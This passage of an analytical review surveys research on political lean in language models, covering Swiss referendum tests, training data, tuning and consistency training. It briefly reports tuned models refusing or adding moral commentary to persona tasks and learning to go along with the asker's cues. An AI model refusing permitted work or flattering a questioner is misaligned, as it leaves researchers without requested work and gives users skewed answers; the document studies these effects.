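Letting a model write freely before it chooses can also move its position. In English-only tests, Debevc and colleagues compared direct multiple-choice answers with choices made after a written reply. With Qwen's step-by-step reasoning mode on, its scores after a written reply were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian. With the mode off, the shifts were about 0.7 points on each axis and could have been due to chance. These sizes are rough because the comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model. Misreading of the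 replies is unlikely to explain the shifts, because the final choice matched the position stated in the reply 95 per cent of the time.

### A policy questionnaire and real referendums

The choice of questions may matter more than anything else in the prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by citing David Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean the same way on many questionnaires. Barmettler tested whether the lean also extends to real political decisions.

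66 models answered 67 policy questions from Smartvote, a website that helps Swiss voters choose candidates. Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. All 66 models were left of the parliament's average position, and they generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

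Eight leading models then voted on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. Most of the models agreed more with Die Mitte, a centre party, or the centre-right FDP than with any other party. The models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. All eight shifted away from the left, and a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its position on the referendums.

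Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has visible drawbacks. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 2512 fit the description of caution. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones. Since left-wing parties recommend change more often, a model that rejects nearly everything will seem to move right. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a tendency to vote no can't fully explain their shift.

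The contrast between principles and policies is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. One Smartvote question is about a specific policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The two tests also differed in their answer scales and in how Barmettler measured each party's position.

Memorisation is another possible cause. GPT-5.4's votes matched the result in 98 per cent of the referendums, and its training data may have included news reports of those results. Barmettler argues that memorisation wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with, but a model that repeated memorised results would agree most with the parties usually on the winning side, and these may well include centre parties. Two models with known release dates matched the results slightly less often on referendums held after their release, but each had only eight such referendums, too few to settle the question.

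GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only 50 per cent. Mistral voted yes on 17 per cent of the proposals in German and on 82 per cent of those it answered in Romansh. Debevc and colleagues found that language changed the political personas' scores but not their relative positions. The average shift between languages can be small in some models and very large in others.

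In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) used no questions and instead measured how well ten models predict the text of party manifestos. They ranked five party families by predictability in each of ten languages and averaged the ranks. A family scores 4 if it is always the most predictable and 2 if it is treated evenly. Social democrats scored 3.0 to 3.3 and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8. But conservatives scored 2.4 to 3.1, usually well above socialist and other left parties, which scored 1.5 to 2.2. Models seem to predict the large mainstream parties more easily, which is not the same as leaning left.

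### Racial equality and concrete policing measures

A model could plausibly look liberal on general statements about race and moderate or conservative on measures to change policing. This is an inference from the Swiss result, because none of these studies tested the same models on both kinds of item with matching prompts.

The items differ in the way Barmettler describes. Agreeing that slavery and discrimination have held Black Americans back does not commit a respondent to any policy, whereas the CES proposal for 10 per cent fewer police states what people would give up. A model that rejected change as consistently as Grok did in the Swiss case would oppose all eight policing proposals, which would count as seven conservative answers and one liberal one. It could still score low on racial resentment.

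Two results offer some indirect support. Barmettler cites a 2024 study by Tanise Ceron and others in which models leaned left on welfare and the environment but right on law and order. The 39 models in the CES comparison were also closer to the median voter on policing than on healthcare. But neither result involves statements about racial equality, and in real conversations the newer chatbots' replies leaned liberal on both racial justice and criminal justice reform.

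A direct test would give each model the racial resentment items and a balanced set of sentencing and policing measures, with the answer options in every order. Half the measures would move current policy in a liberal direction and half in a conservative one. A model biased against change would then reject both halves, while one that leans conservative on crime would reject only the liberal half.

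### Changes in size and changes in direction

Several of these effects changed the size of the tilt but not its direction. Paraphrasing moved Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 by three points, but both stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant. In the larger Gemma and Qwen models, the average tilt persisted when the language, labels or option order changed, and if anything it grew when the models wrote a reply first. Rewording the CES prompt left most answers unchanged in models that kept answering.

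If the set of items is unbalanced, a preference for one answer position can also reverse a tilt, as the policing example shows, and so can a habit of accepting or rejecting every proposal. The risk is greatest with base models and very small models, but it extends to Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 2512, which are neither. Selective refusals could also reverse a tilt, but these studies can't show how often, because a refused question has no answer to count.

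Changing the questionnaire moved the Swiss results from the left to the centre. Averaging over versions of the prompt can't correct for the effect of the questionnaire, because they all contain the same questions.

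## Whether the tilt comes from training data or tuning

Rewording a questionnaire usually changes the size of the tilt more than its direction, so much of the tilt probably comes from how developers train the models. Researchers have proposed three explanations, and all could be partly right.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The text that base models learn from leans left | Base models already lean left, most of all on the issues where the text does |
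| The example answers and preferences used in tuning lean left | Base models are near the centre and their tuned versions are further left |
| Training for truthfulness or harmlessness has a political side effect | Models move left even if the training material isn't about politics, mainly on questions where one answer conflicts with evidence or could demean a group |

### Training on partisan text

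In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and others trained existing models further on partisan text, which shifted the models' answers to political propositions. The models' political leanings also carried over into other tasks. Their positions were only moderately stable when the researchers reworded the prompts and propositions.

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on 4.7 million tweets each. One set came from users who followed only Democratic politicians and the other from users who followed only Republican ones. The researchers took 30 people and groups from an ANES survey of April 2020 and had each copy complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A program then rated the completions as positive, neutral or negative.

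With the best wording, the comparison gave the correct answer about which party felt warmer towards a person or group for about 29 of the 30 items. The items included white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. The incorrect answer was for white people, whom Republicans rated only 5.9 points more warmly than Democrats did on a 100-point scale.

The test was easier than that score suggests. Comparing the tone of the tweets that mentioned each name gave the right answer for 28 items. About two-thirds of the models' completions also appeared in the tweets they were trained on, so the models were often just repeating them. Both experiments used text chosen for its politics, and neither tested whether ordinary training text has a similar effect.

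### The politics of ordinary training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the public training datasets of three models. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
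| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, base training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferences | OLMo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the imbalance was greatest in the tuning material. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on human-labelled news articles, the classifier misclassified 41 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 25 per cent of the right-leaning ones, usually as neutral.

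Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, grouped into eight issues. Across those issues, the documents' stance and the model's stance had an average correlation of 0.88.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The left-wing position is to support about half of the policies, such as expanded social welfare, and to oppose the others, such as restrictive migration policy. Any two sources that lean left on most issues will therefore correlate strongly, whether or not one learned from the other. The four base-training datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

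Law and order, the issue closest to policing, was an exception to the general lean, with the weakest stance in nearly all the datasets and in most of the models' answers. This fits the first explanation, since models also disagree about policing far more than about healthcare in the CES comparison. However, the program that identified documents' stances made the most false identifications on law and order, which could have hidden a real leaning.

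Left-leaning documents often dealt with the rights of racial minorities, while right-leaning ones often dealt with gun laws and law enforcement. A model could therefore learn a liberal view of racial equality and a more mixed view of policing from the same data, though Ceron and colleagues did not test this.

### Base models beside their tuned versions

The effect of tuning is easier to isolate because researchers can ask a model the same questions before and after tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with the CES items and three models. On their 2022 scale, the average strong Democrat is at −3.06 and the average strong Republican at about +4.2. The base positions for Qwen and Falcon in the table are calculated from the size of the shift.

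| Model | Base version, 2022 | Tuned version, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 0.65 | about −2.75 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | about 0.15 | about −2.75 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.73 | about −2.75 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

All three models moved left and ended up close to the average strong Democrat. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the tilt or greatly amplifies it.

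Other studies also found a stronger leftward tilt in tuned models. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of bias were often unstable, but that tuned models were generally further left. Yujin Potter and others found that 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and that tuning strengthened the preference. In 2023, Santurkar and others found that answers from OpenAI's base models were closest to those of moderates, while answers from a tuned model were closest to those of liberals.

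According to *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Llama 3.1 moved left even though its developers used no reinforcement learning at any stage. They trained it on example answers and directly on preferences. People often attribute the tilt to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well with raters. None of these studies measured the raters' own politics, so the idea that liberal raters cause the tilt remains largely untested.

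The base-versus-tuned comparison combines all the issues, so it doesn't show how much tuning changed the answers on policing. The tuned versions of these three models all score 0.12 on the policing scale, where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the median voter at 0.43. If their base versions were near the median voter, tuning also moved them left on policing, but by much less than the overall shift might suggest.

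### Whether base models can be surveyed

A base model that answers at random can also land near the centre, so the starting positions in this comparison may mean little.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, tested how consistently language models answer survey questions. They gave more than thirty models ten questions from the European Values Study, each with five possible answers. Every question appeared in 5,760 versions, which combined 120 orders of the answers, eight languages, three ways of ending the prompt, and letters or numbers as labels. They kept only the models that gave their most common answer at least 40 per cent of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. The seven models that passed were all tuned, including the tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B.

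Lerner and Yvon conclude from this result that surveys can't measure the political bias of base models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found a related problem in some base models, which don't produce "yes" or "no" when asked a question directly.

The scores in the CES comparison somewhat support the objection. The midpoint between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican is about 0.6, which is roughly what a model would score if it chose every answer by coin toss. Qwen's base version scored about 0.65.

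Aldahoul and colleagues checked that the base models weren't answering at random. Each model's most common answer was the same in both answer orders more than 85 per cent of the time. But a model that supports most proposals regardless of their content would also pass this check, and could still score near the centre.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for Llama's base version, which was well left of centre in 2022, because random answers pull a score towards the middle. Llama was also the largest of the three models. But its base version was closer to the centre on the 2024 items, so this is only weak evidence that base training had already given it a lean.

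Tuning could also make a model's existing leaning more visible in its survey score without changing which answers it favours. Suppose a base model gives the liberal answer a probability of 60 per cent on every item. If researchers record the most common of ten replies to each item and split ties evenly, about 73 per cent of the recorded answers will be liberal. If tuning then multiplies the log odds of the liberal answer by ten, its probability rises to 98 per cent and practically every recorded answer is liberal.

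The tilt may come at least partly from tuning. The three base models mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as evenly as the median voter, while the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. But tuning is unlikely to have affected every question equally, since it also changes the effects of different persona traits by different amounts.

Tuning may also influence base models. The developers of Qwen 2.5 used earlier tuned models to filter its training text and to write some of it, according to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026). Qwen's base and tuned versions were still the furthest apart of the three pairs, although this practice should have made them more alike.

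### Tests that need no direct answer

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* shows a model how a real person answered other questions and has it predict that person's next answer, instead of asking for the model's own opinion. With so many examples, base models mostly produce a valid "yes" or "no". This allows a fairer comparison of base and tuned models, but it measures how they imitate a particular person rather than how they answer by default.

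Lerner and Yvon tested how well models predict the text of party manifestos, which doesn't require the models to answer questions. Base and tuned versions ranked the parties almost identically. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, social democrats scored 3.3 before tuning and 3.1 after, and nationalists scored 0.4 before and 0.6 after, where a score of 2 means even treatment. For speeches in the European Parliament, the correlation between the two versions was 0.97 or higher. Lerner and Yvon conclude that this kind of unequal treatment comes from base training and that tuning hardly affects it.

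Their result doesn't contradict the CES comparison, because predicting a party's words well doesn't require agreeing with them. Someone who has read hundreds of conservative manifestos could complete one accurately and still vote against the party. *The Neutral Mask* similarly concludes that tuning has only a shallow effect on Llama 3.1 and leaves its partisan structure intact. Base training may teach a model what each side thinks, and tuning may then determine which side's answer it gives when nobody specifies one.

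Models also seem to learn during tuning to go along with the person asking. In the study of sycophancy and related biases, four of five base models changed their answers in response to cues, such as a suggested answer, only 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as their tuned versions did. If the default tilt comes partly from adjusting to an imagined questioner, base models should show much less of that adjustment.

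### Truthfulness and harmlessness

Training can also have unintended political effects. During tuning, a reward model scores a language model's possible answers so that the language model learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and others trained reward models to prefer true statements, then checked how these models scored political ones. Training for truthfulness strengthened the preference for left-leaning statements in larger models, according to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026).

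One possible reason is that left-leaning positions agree with the scientific consensus on some subjects, such as climate change, and the reward models extended the association to others. Another is that the collections of true and false statements contained political content. Either way, the experiment shows that a leaning can arise without anyone rewarding liberal opinions, but not how much of the tilt in a finished chatbot comes from this source.

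More recent evidence about harmlessness is indirect. Labat and colleagues gave their seven consistent models 24 questions, and the models agreed on only a few. In all eight languages, all seven rejected the statement that men should have more right to a job than women. They also agreed almost completely that same-sex couples make equally good parents and that taxes should go towards preventing pollution. Their answers on whether people have a duty to have children, and whether work should come before leisure, varied with the language and trivial changes to the prompt.

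Labat and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training explains this pattern, since it discourages statements that demean a group or condone damage to the environment. But the models were inconsistent on whether employers should favour a country's own citizens over immigrants, a policy that also singles out a group. No base model was consistent enough for comparison, so the cause is uncertain.

If the suggestion is right, tuning should affect survey items on race more than those on policing. Safety training discourages statements like agreeing that Black Americans would be as well off as white Americans if they tried harder, but it doesn't discourage support for putting 10 per cent more police on the street.

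Evidence from other tasks suggests that tuning affects how models treat race, but unevenly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a study in which tuned models favoured Black job applicants and base models did so much more weakly. It also describes a 2024 study that found little prejudice when a prompt stated a person's race but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English, particularly in models tuned on human feedback.

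### Speaking for people with hostile views

A silicon sample also has to include people with hostile views. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of six models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Each prompt described a person's identity and their attitude toward a group, and the model completed the person's opinion. A persona might be a white person who dislikes Black people, a Republican who likes Democrats, or a Muslim who feels neutral about atheists.

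The tuned models received an extra instruction not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant. GPT-4o then judged the 5,400 completions.

| Result | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion matched the attitude in the prompt | nearly 80% | nearly 20 points lower |
| Said something negative about the group | about a third | about 9% |

A third of the prompts specified dislike. The base models expressed about as much negativity as the prompts called for, while the tuned models expressed roughly a quarter of that amount. Without the extra instruction, about 40 per cent of the tuned models' completions included moral commentary, compared with 1 per cent of the base models'. With the extra instruction, the tuned models moralised less but refused more often.

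The difference between tuned and base models depended on the kind of group. When the identities were political parties, tuned models gave opinions that matched the prompt almost as often as base models did. Developers seem to have trained the models to treat a Republican's dislike of Democrats as more acceptable than some other kinds of dislike. The main results don't include separate percentages for race, but racist beliefs were the stated reason for one refusal.

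Hostile answers could decline less on the racial resentment scale because its items only ask for agreement or disagreement, which models may avoid less than writing an insult.

Using base models instead can make usable answers harder to collect. In another experiment, Lyman and colleagues had the models stand in for 1,322 survey respondents and list four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. Most tuned models stopped after giving the requested words, but most base models kept writing. Both the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B failed so often that the researchers dropped the model.

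The tuned models were closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups, but their words were more positive and less extreme than people's. Real respondents and base models both described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and tuning greatly reduced that difference. Tuning therefore made these descriptions more favourable to Republicans, relative to Democrats, even though it moves answers to policy questions to the left. The descriptions also became fairer to the parties but less like those Americans gave.

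Further training on survey answers may not fully restore the missing views. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models to reproduce people's political opinions, using data that included ANES. All the training methods worked less well for centrist and right-leaning groups. The cause could be a bias in the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, or that those groups' opinions are harder to learn from survey data.

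### What developers and the US government ask for

Developers now say they want political neutrality, but they define it mostly by how a model treats users and arguments. OpenAI's public specification for its models includes neutrality goals, and in October 2025 the company published an evaluation that scores individual replies for five kinds of bias. In November 2025, Anthropic released a test that gives a model matching requests from opposing political sides and checks whether it treats them alike. Anthropic also gives Claude a standing instruction about even-handedness.

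A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It opposes building concepts such as critical race theory and systemic racism into models. This is directly relevant to the racial resentment scale, which asks whether generations of slavery and discrimination have held Black Americans back. Officials may disagree about whether a model that says yes is being truthful or ideological.

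### Consistency training

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to train a model to treat both sides alike. They started with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, and about 1,000 prompts. For some prompts, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply. It then rewarded Qwen for replies that fell midway between the two, provided they were also helpful:

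reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

Because the scores were multiplied, a balanced reply that avoided the question received little or no reward. For the remaining prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness, which discouraged refusals and hedging.

The researchers tested the result on 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each topic, the model had to argue both for and against it. GPT-5.5 judged whether the model used similar language and framing for both sides, and how helpful each reply was.

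| Model | Similar language and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model did better than every leading model tested, although it is much smaller than most of them. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses different prompts, its score rose from 82 to 98 per cent. Simply giving Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instruction made their language more balanced but their replies less helpful by about the same amount.

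Phan and colleagues call their second measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is the average helpfulness of all the replies. A model that was fully helpful to one side and half as helpful to the other could score 75 per cent, the same as a model that was 75 per cent helpful to both. The balance score also depends on where Gemini places the two extremes. If its left-leaning examples are mild and its right-leaning ones severe, the midpoint will be too far right.

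In a test of choices between outcomes for different groups, the original Qwen valued the lives of every non-white group less than white people's lives. After training, the values were much closer to equal.

### Even-handedness and survey answers

A high score for even-handedness doesn't mean that a model's own answers are neutral. A model that writes equally good essays for and against mandatory minimum sentences gets full marks for treating the two requests alike, but it can still answer "Support" every time to a survey question on ending such sentences. Refusing to write either essay can also count as even-handed.

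Two tests of political balance can give very different results. The table compares the scores Phan and colleagues measured on Anthropic's test with the share of one-sided replies in the Washington Post's June 2026 test.

| Model | Even-handedness | Replies with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 40% |

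Gemini and GPT-5.5 are almost equal on the first measure and 73 points apart on the second. In Anthropic's test, users request help for a particular side, while the Post just asked political questions. A model may help conservatives as readily as liberals when they ask, and still give mainly liberal arguments when nobody specifies a side.

Phan and colleagues also had Qwen choose between US policy proposals before and after consistency training, which taught it to treat opposing requests alike. Qwen became almost perfectly even-handed, but its policy choices stayed in the same general range, though they were somewhat more centrist. The researchers note that the midpoint between two parties isn't necessarily the position most people agree on. A developer who wanted a model's survey answers to match the public's would have to train for that separately, after deciding whether a chatbot should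 answer such questions at all.
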